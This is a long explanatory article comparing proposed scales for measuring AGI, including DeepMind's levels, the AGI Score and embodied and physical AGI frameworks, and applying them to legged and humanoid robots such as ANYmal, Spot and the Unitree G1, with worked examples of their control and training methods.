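Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the DeepMind table a valuable starting point but object to its two columns. Generality comes in degrees, they argue, and a policymaker needs to know how general a system is in order to forecast its effects. Besides a zero grade for systems that can't do a task in any domain, they propose five grades:

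- **G.1, single speciality.** The system masters one task, such as one game, and can't transfer its ability even to closely related ones.
- **G.2, task domain mastery.** It masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- **G.3, multiple task domain mastery.** It works across domains that need different cognitive abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
- **G.4, majority task domain mastery.** It works across most domains of human cognitive work.
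- **G.5, fully general.** It can do every human cognitive task.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving taxi at G.2, and two older language models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at G.3. This improves on the DeepMind table, which puts a Go program and a self-driving car in the same column. But the grades rely on a notion of "domain" that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't define precisely. They give driving G.2 because they treat it as a bundle of tasks. Someone who saw driving as one task could argue for G.1, so the earlier problem of how to count tasks remains.

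The top grades again count only cognitive tasks. Physical action is graded separately, under efficacy, which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. Systems in a simulation get low efficacy grades, systems that act through people get higher ones, and systems that move physical objects themselves get the highest. AlphaGo gets E.1 and Waymo gets E.4. The top grade is E.5, and the example given for it is a fully autonomous humanoid.

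Grading machines by efficacy suits regulators, because a machine that can crush a hand needs more oversight than one that can do no worse than lose a game. But a high efficacy grade is not evidence of skill, because efficacy measures consequences, and even a clumsy robot can have many consequences in a crowded kitchen.

### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors, replaces levels with a percentage. The method comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up from about a century of test results. Hendrycks and his co-authors chose ten broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10 percent. A score of 100 percent would mean AGI. They published results for two OpenAI models in October 2025:

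| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

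GPT-5's total is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. The zero is for storing new information over the long term, such as remembering last week's conversation or a correction the user has made.

Hendrycks and his co-authors left out motor skill and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

The framework still includes a few abilities related to movement. Its speed category covers reaction time and how quickly and accurately a system moves a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, and its working memory category covers keeping track of one's location. A system can therefore earn credit for moving a cursor to a picture of a cup but not for picking up the cup. This separation of mind from actuator is hard to defend, because two robots with identical hands can differ greatly in how well their software uses those hands.

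A high score would also not show that a system can cope with new conditions, which is most of the difficulty for robots. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* supports the fixed list of abilities because a developer can't drop the ones on which a system does badly. But it notes that breadth here means coverage of many domains and doesn't include transfer to new conditions.

The numbers are now out of date. In August 2026 the framework's official page still used GPT-4 and GPT-5 as its examples, but GPT-5 is no longer close to the leading models. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the general capability index of the research group Epoch AI, while Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, scores about 162.5.

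The change is much larger on ARC-AGI-3, the test in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments. *Tycho* (2026), which describes a program for solving the test's puzzles, lists the best results under standard conditions. The best model scored 0.51 percent in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra later reached 62.7 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2 percent by November 22. These results mainly reflect on-the-spot reasoning, so they can't be converted into an AGI Score for 2026, but they make it risky to quote 57 percent as the state of the art.

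### A measure that penalizes imbalance

An average allows strength in one ability to make up for total failure in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that mental abilities depend on each other, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. Fourati therefore replaces the average with a family of averages:

AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

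Each s is the score for one ability, from 0 to 1, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, so it is replaced by the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which lets strengths offset weaknesses even less. For a system with two abilities, scored at 1 and 0.25, these three averages are about 0.63, 0.5 and 0.4. If both scores were 0.5, all three averages would be 0.5.

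A single zero score makes the geometric mean (p = 0) zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. For GPT-5, Fourati used an earlier total of 58 percent. The result was 58 percent at p = 1, 50 percent at p = 0.5, 16 percent at p = 0, and almost zero at the negative values tested. The final measure averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-5 24 percent and lowers GPT-4 from 27 to 7 percent.

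Nearly all of GPT-5's fall comes from its zero for memory storage. Fourati also tried a hypothetical model that scores 30 percent on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Applied to the published row above, this change raises the ordinary average only from 57 to 60 percent, but raises the geometric mean from about 15 to about 54 percent.

Replacing zero with one hundredth instead of one millionth raises the geometric mean of GPT-5's published scores from about 15 percent to about 39 percent. The figure of 24 percent therefore depends partly on an arbitrary constant. Fourati supports it by pointing out that GPT-5's best version scored about 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24 than to 58, but a rough match with one other test is weak evidence.

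Penalizing weak abilities more heavily than an average does still makes sense for robots. A household robot that plans well but can't grip anything will fail at almost every chore, and an average hides this. The penalty also makes the decision to leave out physical skill matter much more. Suppose a language model scored 100 percent on all ten abilities, then scored zero on motor skill, added as an eleventh. Its average would fall only to 91 percent, but its geometric mean would fall to about 28 percent.

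### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 a Google DeepMind group that again included Morris and Legg published a framework with a different list. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

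Unlike the AGI Score, this framework includes motor control, which Burnell and colleagues define as the ability "to control a body or robotic actuators". They place it under generation, the faculty of producing outputs, alongside text, speech and computer control. They separate carrying out an action from choosing it, a division similar to the one between a robot's controller and the software that chooses its tasks. The lists for learning and memory also include skills that come with practice.

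The framework gives far less space to touch, which it mentions together with smell and the sense of temperature. Burnell and colleagues say these senses could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking or manufacturing, but they consider the senses' importance for intelligence unclear. They do not break these senses down into abilities the way they do sight and hearing.

Under one published proposal, evaluators would test a system on private tasks for each of ten faculties, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and work out what share of those people the system beats in each faculty. The result is a profile of the system's ten positions. A system that falls well short in one faculty probably can't do some things that most people can, and the profile shows this without a special average.

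Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the tests within a faculty, and that choice affects how much motor control would count. If a tester averages them, a language model could score very well on generation by writing, speaking and using a computer, and its inability to move anything would barely lower its score. Reporting motor control separately would prevent this. Speed is not one of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it across all of them. This is sensible for robots, which need to react quickly to catch their balance.

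They would also test the whole system, with its built-in tools, instead of trying to isolate the model. This can make a large difference. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent when the testing software preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

The paper profiles only hypothetical systems, because many of the tests did not exist yet. The accompanying announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The contest did not ask for tests of motor control, which falls under generation.

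### Five levels of embodied AGI

Researchers who work on robots have started from the opposite end. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, define embodied AGI as AI with a body that interacts in a human-like way and does diverse, open-ended tasks in the real world as well as people do. They also borrow from the levels of driving automation:

- **L1:** The robot reliably does one well-defined task, such as grasping objects. It may cope with new lighting or a new layout.
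- **L2:** It breaks an instruction into simpler actions, such as grasping and then cutting, but only within a fixed library of skills.
- **L3:** It does very different kinds of task, such as grasping and dancing, and adjusts when the situation or the instruction changes. It is not yet reliable on entirely new tasks.
- **L4:** It copes with a broad range of tasks it has never seen.
- **L5:** It can meet a wide range of people's daily needs, and understands emotions and social relationships.

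The order of the levels treats variety of tasks as more important than variety of places. Coping with new places is enough only for L1, and every higher level requires more kinds of task. A robot that passed Wozniak's coffee test in any home but could do nothing else would be at L1, or at L2 if finding the mug and pushing the buttons count as separate tasks. Wang and Sun note that an L1 task typically needs its own purpose-built robot.

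The scale also includes requirements that have little to do with the range of tasks a robot can do. From L3 on, a robot needs a full set of senses, including hearing, although touch is optional at L3. L5 requires human-like thinking, including self-awareness. Morris and colleagues excluded requirements like this because they wanted to rate what systems do, not how they do it. A robot that could do every job in a house and a hospital but had no sense of self would not reach L5. That seems wrong for a scale of generality, though it may be reasonable for one that describes an ideal companion.

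In 2025 Wang and Sun judged the field to be between L1 and L2. They thought robots had become much better at handling new surroundings than at taking on new kinds of task. That judgement predates the robots of 2026.

### Four dimensions of physical AGI

The most recent proposal, and the hardest to apply, is *Physical AI*, a monograph that the Shanghai AI Laboratory released in October 2026. It defines physical AGI as a system that can solve unfamiliar real-world problems in many domains about as well as capable humans, and can act reliably in the physical world. It describes such a system along four dimensions, without numbered levels.

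Breadth is the range of physical conditions in which the system works, including different objects, places, tools, tasks and bodies. The Shanghai team warns against measuring breadth by counting named tasks, because many of them use the same grasp and motion, while a small change in friction can require quite different control. Depth is how well the system performs within that range, including how well it notices a slip and recovers from it. Breadth and depth correspond to generality and performance in the DeepMind table.

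Plasticity is the ability to acquire or revise a skill when the existing ones fail. Its measure is how much practice, time, computing, supervision and risk the change requires, including demonstrations and manual adjustments by people. This makes it close to Chollet's idea of intelligence. Continuity is whether the robot keeps what it has learned without losing older skills or the ability to learn more.

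To make this testable, the monograph introduces the "capability boundary", the limit of the conditions in which a system meets a stated standard with a fixed amount of computing, practice and human help. Suppose the standard is to open a door in nine attempts out of ten without help. A robot might manage this for light doors but fail on heavy ones because its gripper slips off the handle. There are then three ways in which it might come to open a heavy door:

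- **Direct transfer:** A grip that the robot already knows turns out to work. It has learned nothing new.
- **Episodic adaptation:** The robot fails a few times and finds a better grip, but has to start again the next day.
- **Persistent capability expansion:** It keeps the better grip, can now open heavy doors to the required standard, and still opens the light ones.

Only persistent expansion moves the boundary. The distinction is useful because videos of robots doing something "new" rarely show which of the three has happened. A task that is new to the viewer may have been in the training data, which is why the Shanghai team wants developers to report prior training separately. A tester therefore needs both the developer's records and repeated visits over weeks or months, and few outsiders will have either.

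The monograph also sets no threshold for any of the four dimensions, so two testers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a robot has reached physical AGI. This matters less for comparing robots, because a description of what a robot can handle is more informative than a grade.

### One imagined robot on every scale

A hypothetical robot has four legs and no arm. It walks over gravel, stairs and wet grass in places it has never been, about as surely as an average adult hillwalker. It follows a route that a person draws on a map, and it doesn't understand speech. Its training did not include ice. After slipping for a few minutes on a frozen path, it adjusts its steps and stops falling, but it loses the adjustment when someone switches it off.

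| Scale | Result for the imagined robot |
|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Level 2, Competent Narrow AI |
| Grades of generality | G.1, or G.2 if stairs and slopes count as separate tasks |
| AGI Score | Close to 0%, with perhaps a point or two for reaction time and keeping track of its location |
| Coherence measure | Below 1% |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | No total; good at the walking part of motor control, very low on most faculties |
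| Embodied AGI | L1 |
| Physical AGI | No total; broad in terrain but not in tasks, good depth, some plasticity, no continuity |

Every scale that gives an overall result puts the robot near the bottom for generality, but for different reasons. It gets almost nothing on the AGI Score because the test doesn't include walking, and it is at L1 because walking is its only task. Only the physical AGI dimensions cover the variety of ground it can cross and what happened on the ice. Even there, a tester would have to check that the robot had found a new way of walking and had not reused one it already had for wet grass.

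Suppose a technician connects the robot to one of the leading language models of late 2026, so that it can hold a conversation, write reports and solve equations. Its legs and walking software stay the same. If the robot and the language model are rated as a single system, the robot moves to the general column of the DeepMind table, and its AGI Score rises to about what the language model would score alone. It remains at L1 as an embodied system because it still performs only one physical task.

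Suppose the technician replaces the language model with an arm and software that can do ten kitchen chores and combine them on request. The robot could then reach L2 and would have more breadth as a physical system, but it would return to the narrow column of the DeepMind table, and its AGI Score would again be close to zero.

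## Four-legged robots such as Spot and ANYmal

The imagined hillwalking robot is close to machines that already exist. ANYmal, developed by ETH Zurich and its spin-off ANYbotics, has twelve motors, three in each leg, and one version weighs about 55 kg. Spot, made by the American company Boston Dynamics, has much the same layout and inspects factories, mines and nuclear sites. Both can cross unprepared ground. How general this makes them depends on what commands their software accepts and how much of their skill engineers built in.

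### Planning forces with a model

A legged robot moves by pushing its feet against the ground. Model predictive control, the older of the two main methods, calculates how hard each foot should push over the next fraction of a second. Kim, Di Carlo and colleagues used it on Mini Cheetah, a small quadruped at MIT, in *Highly Dynamic Quadruped Locomotion via Whole-Body Impulse Control and Model Predictive Control* (2019).

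Their controller treats the robot as a single lump of mass, which keeps the calculation fast. A scheduler fixes in advance which feet will be on the ground at each moment of the coming stride. The controller then looks for the foot forces with the lowest cost:

cost = Σ ( ‖x − x_ref‖_Q + ‖f‖_R )

Here x is the body's predicted position, tilt and speed at one step of the plan, x_ref is their desired values, and f is the set of foot forces. Engineers choose the weights Q and R, which set the penalties for departing from the desired motion and for using force. Σ sums these penalties over all the steps of the plan.

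The forces must also be physically possible. A foot can push on the ground but can't pull on it, and its forward or sideways push can't exceed μ times its downward push, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.5 and a foot presses down with 40 newtons, it can push forward with at most 20 newtons.

The robot carries out only the first step of the plan, measures the result and plans again. *Adaptive MPC-based quadrupedal robot control under periodic disturbances* (2025) also describes this loop. Mini Cheetah replanned 30 to 40 times a second. A second controller ran 500 times a second and used a more detailed model, which included the legs, to convert the forces into joint commands. The robot reached 3.7 metres per second and used six gaits, or patterns of footfalls. Its operators could change gait by changing only the schedule.

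The method works well when its model is accurate. On a greasy floor, μ may be much lower than the controller's value, and the foot slides. Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues (2023) note in *ANYmal Parkour* that model predictive control tends to fail when feet slip or the robot's estimate of the terrain is wrong. Such control also usually allows only the feet to make contact, so the robot can't use a knee to climb onto a high box.

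### Learning to walk in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a program develops the walking strategy instead of an engineer. It tries out movements in a simulator, scores the results with a number called the reward, and adjusts a policy, usually a neural network, to increase that reward. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) describes training a policy on thousands of simulated ANYmals at once with a single graphics processor. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for uneven ground.

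Their policy receives the body's speed and rate of turn, the direction of gravity, the angle and speed of every joint, its own previous output, and 108 measurements of the height of the surrounding ground. It also receives a command that gives a heading and a speed. Its output is a target angle for each joint, which a simple formula then turns into torque, or turning force:

τ = kp(q* − q) − kd·q̇

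In this formula, τ is the torque, q* is the target angle, q is the actual angle, and q̇ is the joint's turning speed. The constant kp acts like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and kd acts like a damper that resists the joint's motion.

Suppose kp is 80 and kd is 2, with angles in radians and torque in newton-metres. The target is 0.9, and the joint is at 0.8, moving towards the target at 1.5 radians per second. The torque is 80 × 0.1 − 2 × 1.5 = 5. If the joint is still moving at that speed when it reaches 0.88, the torque is 80 × 0.02 − 3 = −1.4, so the motor brakes. Because the joint behaves like a spring, the leg also gives a little when it hits a stone. A policy can make the leg press harder on the ground by choosing a target that the leg can't reach. A stationary joint exerts 20 newton-metres when the target is 0.25 radians beyond its actual position.

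In this arrangement, the policy typically updates its targets 30 to 100 times a second, while the motor formula runs 500 to 2,000 times a second, according to *Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots* (2023), a paper on two-legged robots.

The reward determines what kind of walking emerges. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, used seven terms for ANYmal:

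| Term | What it rewards or penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | Speed in the commanded direction, up to 0.6 m/s | 0.05 |
| Turning | Turning speed in the commanded direction, up to 0.6 radians per second | 0.05 |
| Steady body | Little sideways drift, rolling or pitching | 0.04 |
| Foot clearance | The share of swinging feet that are higher than the ground around them | 0.01 |
| Body contact | Minus one for each contact other than a foot | 0.02 |
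| Smoothness | A penalty for abrupt changes in where the feet should go | 0.025 |
| Torque | A penalty for the total torque of the motors | 0.00002 |

Every term in the reward concerns how the body moves. Below 0.6 m/s, the speed term is e^(−2(v − 0.6)²), where v is the speed. It is 1 at 0.6 m/s and about 0.61 at 0.1 m/s. The term has a weight of 0.05, so slowing down that much lowers the reward by 0.05 × 0.39, or about 0.02. Knocking one knee on the ground lowers it by the same amount.

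No simulator reproduces real ground exactly, and a policy trained in only one simulated environment may depend on its quirks. Engineers therefore randomly vary the simulated physics. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot a different coefficient of friction, between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to its sensor readings and pushed it every ten seconds, changing its speed by up to 1 m/s. They also adjusted the difficulty of the terrain to each robot's progress, with steps ranging from 5 cm high at the easiest level to 20 cm at the hardest. A robot that crossed its patch of ground moved on to a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the required distance moved back to an easier one.

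A simulator can also supply information that a real robot cannot measure. Lee and colleagues used this in the teacher-student method. They first trained a teacher policy that received the exact shape of the ground around each foot, the friction, the contact forces and any outside push. They then trained a student to copy the teacher's outputs, but gave it only about two seconds of readings from the joints and motion sensors. The student ran on the real robot. A similar network trained without a teacher failed to learn to balance.

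The student has to infer from its recent movements what the teacher received directly. To check whether it did, Lee and colleagues trained another network to estimate friction from the student's internal signals. When ANYmal walked onto a wet whiteboard, the estimate fell as soon as the first foot slipped. It rose again about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground.

### ANYmal in mud, on a mountain and over boxes

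Lee and colleagues trained their policy only in simulation, on rigid hills, steps and stairs. The real ANYmal then walked through mud, snow, rubble, undergrowth and running water without cameras. It averaged 0.45 m/s on moss and 0.34 m/s in mud, while an earlier controller managed about 0.20 m/s on each and often fell. With a 10 kg load, 22.7 percent of its weight, it climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm, although the simulation never included a load. The earlier controller couldn't climb any step with that load.

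The policy also controlled two robots through four 60-minute missions without a failure in an underground search contest run by DARPA, the US military research agency. But it could only make them trot, and it had no information about the ground ahead. Lee and colleagues write that the robot will walk off a cliff if someone commands it to.

In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) had ANYmal build a map of the terrain ahead from laser or camera measurements. Such maps are often wrong. Deep snow can look like solid ground, and a low branch can look like a tall obstacle. The new student policy therefore learned to combine the map with readings from the robot's body, and to rely on those readings when the map was misleading.

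In tests with single steps, the robot reliably climbed up to 30.5 cm, while the version without a map began to fail at 20 cm. The robot's top speed on flat ground doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 m/s. The best-known test was a 2.2 km hike on the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland. The route climbed 120 m and included wet rock and tree roots. ANYmal finished in 78 minutes without falling, compared with the 76 minutes a hiking guide gives for people. It stopped only to have its batteries replaced and a detached shoe fixed. The hike is strong evidence that ANYmal can walk on such terrain, but not that it can find its way, because the policy follows a velocity command that it doesn't produce itself.

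*ANYmal Parkour* added some choice of route. Hoeller and colleagues trained five separate skills (walking, jumping, climbing up, climbing down and crouching) and a policy that picks among them to reach a target position. The robot reached 2 m/s on courses of boxes, gaps and tables. In 1,000 simulated runs on each of three kinds of course, the learned policy scored between 96 and 98 percent. A hand-designed sequence of skills and targets scored 95 percent on one kind of course but only 61 and 75 percent on the other two.

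The selector also used skills in ways the designers had not planned. It used the jumping skill to turn the robot in place in narrow spaces, because training for that skill had included turning on small boxes. If a table was too low to crawl under, the robot climbed over it. These are modest examples of using old skills in new situations, though all of them still move the body to a target. The system consisted of eight neural networks, and Hoeller and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of obstacle would require retraining some of them.

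### Faster robots and other bodies

Quadrupeds have since become much faster. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) reports a learned policy that ran the commercial Spot at over 5.2 m/s, more than three times the top speed of its standard controller. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe HOUND, a robot from KAIST, a university in South Korea, that moves fast over rough ground. Using only its own sensors and computer, it crossed 1.1 km of a campus with stairs and ramps, and 340 m of forest with fallen trees and slippery leaves.

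A single policy selected either trotting, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, or bounding, in which the front legs and hind legs move as pairs. The robot trotted down a staircase at a commanded speed of 1 m/s and bounded over stairs at 4.3 m/s. It peaked at 6 m/s just before landing from a jump down three steps, but could not sustain that speed. Kang and colleagues had compared five gaits and kept these two as the most reliable combination.

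In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) trained one policy on eleven gaits and measured energy use, steadiness and smoothness of movement on seven types of simulated terrain. Every gait was the best at something. The trot, which most learned controllers settle on, used the least energy in only about a quarter of the combinations of speed and terrain. A second policy, which takes minutes to train, learned to pick the gait that suits the user's goal, whether that is low energy use, steadiness or smoothness.

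They also tested the policy, which had trained on a small quadruped called the Unitree Go1, on three other Unitree robots. It controlled all three without retraining. The largest, the B2, has five times the mass of the Go1 and is more than twice as tall. This is zero-shot transfer to a new body, which none of the ANYmal results above involved.

The transfer works because the policy sets the rhythm and length of the steps, the height of the body and how high the feet lift, but not the joint angles. A separate program for each robot calculates those from the lengths of its legs, so engineers supply part of the solution for each new body. The physical tests covered only the Go1 and the Go2, which are about the same size, so the evidence for the larger robots comes from simulation. All four robots also have similar legs. Something similar is possible with two-legged robots. *Scalable and General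 Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) tested one walking policy on twelve humanoids left out of its training, and the policy did nearly as well as policies trained for each robot.

In simulation, Bellegarda and Ijspeert's policy crossed gaps of 0.8 m after training on gaps of up to 0.55 m. It failed mostly on mixed blocks, when the robot met an obstacle off-centre, because the controller mainly moves the feet forwards and back. The policy handles more gaits and bodies than Lee's, but it has not been shown to handle more surfaces, because Bellegarda and Ijspeert did not test it on mud, snow or water.

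### Spot on an inspection round

A commercial inspection uses much more than a walking policy. An operator usually first drives Spot along the route once, marking where it should stop and what it should photograph or measure. Software called Autowalk stores the route, and the robot then repeats it, following the plan that the operator made.

Spot's walking between stops is partly learned. According to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, the older system computed dozens of model predictive control plans with different steps in less than a millisecond and used the one with the best score. Spot typically went hundreds of hours between falls. However, the calculations used a lot of computing power, and changing the scoring to prevent one kind of fall risked causing others.

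Boston Dynamics added a policy to version 4.0 of Spot's software that had learned from over a million simulations with random stairs, ground roughness and friction. The policy handles the part of the stepping strategy that is hard to program, and a model-based controller still does the rest. The company keeps a fleet of test robots walking for more than 2,000 hours a week. When one falls, engineers try to recreate the fall in simulation and may add it to the training set. Spot's walking improves with experience, but the improvement comes from the company's engineers, through a software update.

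By late 2026, Spot's inspection software also used vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Boston Dynamics' *AIVI-Learning Now Powered by Google Gemini Robotics* announced that Google's Gemini and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 models went live for enrolled customers on April 8, 2026. They are used to read gauges, estimate how full a sight glass is, count pallets and detect puddles, not to control the legs. Automation World's *Boston Dynamics and Google Bring Gemini AI to Spot Robot* explains that Orbit, Boston Dynamics' fleet-management software, does this work by analysing images that Spot has collected.

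This makes the product broader in one respect. According to The Robot Report, Boston Dynamics can add new kinds of inspection without disrupting a customer's existing routine, and Orbit can also use pictures from the camera in the gripper of Spot's optional arm. A site that used Spot to look for spills can thus have the same robot read dials as well, on the same route. But all these jobs consist of looking at something and reporting on it. People still have to decide what to inspect and clean up any spills.

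Boston Dynamics has also demonstrated Spot following instructions in ordinary language. Its *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* presents this as pointing to a future in which users rely less on code, so it shouldn't count as part of a normal inspection round. eWeek's *Google, Boston Dynamics Teach Robot Dog ‘Spot’ to See, Think, and Act* (2026) notes that Spot relies almost entirely on its cameras and hardly at all on touch, which is a further limit when it handles objects.

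### Narrow in task, broad in terrain

The walking policies accept very few kinds of command. Lee's takes three numbers, two for the direction of travel and one for turning left, right or not at all. Miki's takes a velocity, and Hoeller's system takes a target position. An operator can use such commands to send ANYmal almost anywhere its legs can carry it, but no combination of them can express a task such as "close the gate" or "find the leak", so the policies can't be tested on such tasks.

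These controllers are narrow mainly because their only task is to move the body as commanded. Goertzel's question of who has to make the change leads to the same conclusion. Often nobody has to change anything for the robot to handle a new surface, but engineers may have to retrain several networks for a new type of obstacle. For a new task such as closing gates, they would have to add a command, a reward and a simulated gate, and probably an arm.

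The policies don't do much better by Chollet's measure. Lee's training settings allow for 10,000 rounds of 80,000 simulated time steps, or 800 million steps for the teacher alone. That is a lot of experience for one skill, although the real robot needed no further practice before it walked in mud.

The case for some generality rests on that last fact. Like a phone's speech recognition, ANYmal has a narrow task but works in a wide range of conditions. It copes with mud, snow, loose rubble, an unexpected load and a misleading map, often in combination, without being told which of them are present. Majumdar argues that a claim of generality has to come with a range. Miki's controller is general over the sort of ground found on a difficult hiking trail, with steps up to about 30 cm, at up to 1.2 m/s. Handling such a large and varied set of conditions takes more than a collection of memorised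 footsteps.

It is less clear how far this goes beyond training. The training had no mud or bushes, but it did have slippery ground, trapped feet and random pushes, which may produce similar readings at the robot's joints. Lee and colleagues found some evidence for this when they decoded the policy's internal signals in dense vegetation. The signals included an estimate of a force pushing against the direction of travel, much like the disturbances in the simulator. The policy probably gets through a bush by responding to it as a steady push, without any information about what a bush is. This transfer is useful, but it works only for surprises that resemble some mixture of slips, bumps and pushes.

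The policy also doesn't learn from the encounter. It adjusts to a slippery surface using about two seconds of sensor history, and its network doesn't change while the robot walks. This is what *Physical AI* calls direct transfer, with no persistent expansion of what the robot can do. ANYmal could cross the same bog a hundred times and wouldn't improve unless engineers retrained it on the recordings.

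## Humanoids that run, dance and fight

Many of the policies behind dancing humanoids contain a single routine each and accept only a command to start, while ANYmal's walking policy can be told where to go. The dancers' software often handles a smaller range of situations than a four-legged inspection robot's does, even though the dancers look far more capable.

### From a video to a dance

Engineers usually teach a humanoid a dance or a flip by motion tracking. They record a person, fit the recording to the robot's body, and train a policy to follow it closely. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) describes the whole process for the Awa Odori, a Japanese festival dance. The robot was a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, which weighs about 35 kg and has 29 motorized joints.

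Shehata started from an ordinary instructional video of a professional dancer, filmed with one camera. Software estimated the dancer's pose in each of 1,032 frames, which cover 43 seconds. A second program then adapted these poses to the robot, a step known as retargeting. Because a robot's limbs and joints differ from a person's, the program searches for joint angles that approximate the dancer's pose while keeping the feet on the ground and staying within the joints' limits.

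The retargeted motion looks right but doesn't account for balance, so a robot that just played it back would probably fall. Retargeting also leaves errors, such as a foot that slides along the floor or an arm that passes through the torso. *Retargeting Matters* (Liu, 2025) found that these errors make the trained policy significantly less robust, particularly in fast or long sequences.

The robot learns to balance through reinforcement learning in simulation, as ANYmal did, but the reward now measures closeness to the recording. A typical one is:

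r = exp(−k·Σ(q_ref − q)²)

q_ref is the angle a joint should have at this moment of the dance, and q is its actual angle. Σ adds the squared differences over all joints, and k sets how strict the reward is. A perfect match gives a reward of 1. Suppose k is 2 and each of the G1's 29 joints is off by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. The sum is 29 × 0.01 = 0.29, so the reward is exp(−0.58), or about 0.56. If every joint is off by 0.3 radians, the reward falls to about 0.005.

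A robot that has strayed that far gets almost no reward whatever it does next, so it learns little. Engineers therefore end an attempt early when the error grows too large. They also start attempts at random points in the recording, so the policy can practise the end of the dance before it can get through the beginning. *Physical AI* explains that a full reward adds up several such terms, including ones for the positions and speeds of body parts, and subtracts penalties for faults such as jerky movement.

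Shehata trained 2,048 simulated robots at once on a single consumer graphics card. Learning the dance from scratch took several nights, and adapting the policy to an edited version took about two hours. One problem was that the real robot's estimate of its own position drifted. Because the policy relied on that estimate, the robot moved across the floor toward the wrong position and fell. Shehata then trained a version with similar drift in the simulation. It earned a lower reward than the previous version (35.4 versus 40.3) but danced better on a real floor.

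After further changes, the G1 completed the dance three times in a row on a hard floor without a safety rope. It also performed continuously for 9.7 minutes, following a routine Shehata had put together from the same recorded material.

The policy behind this is extremely specialized. In Shehata's words, the reference motion is "baked into the trained policy". A counter advances through the stored routine at 50 steps a second, and the network can't load a different dance. Even changing the final pose requires another training run.

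### One controller for many motions

*Chasing Autonomy* (2026), a paper on humanoid running, calls the agility of such methods exceptional but notes that most of them only replay single clips of human motion, such as dance routines or kung fu moves.

Researchers are trying to overcome this with behavior foundation models. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) describes them as controllers that learn from large, varied collections of movement and that engineers can then adapt to many tasks. Engineers still usually train them through motion tracking, but the policy receives the movement to follow as an input, and the recordings may include walking, crouching, reaching and many other movements.

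The form of the command matters as much as the number of recordings. *Physical AI* describes one design in which the command consists of a mask and a list of target positions for parts of the body. The mask contains a 1 for each part that has a target and a 0 for each part the controller can move freely. If the mask is all ones, the robot copies a complete pose. If only the right hand has a 1, the robot has to bring that hand to its target, and the controller determines where to put the feet and the other arm. Zero is a valid target position, so without the mask the controller could not distinguish it from a missing target.

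Engineers vary the mask during training, so one network learns to follow a complete dance, a remote operator's hands or a few chosen points. A new movement therefore doesn't always need a new policy. Engineers can also extend the controller when it can't do something. *Physical AI* describes an experiment from *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025) in which a small added component learned new behaviors while the original network stayed unchanged.

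*Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) compared a version of its model with 3 million parameters, very small compared with language models, against three existing controllers, GMT, TWIST and SONIC. The new model succeeded more often and followed the target movements more closely. One of the test sets may overlap with SONIC's training data, but any overlap would have favored SONIC.

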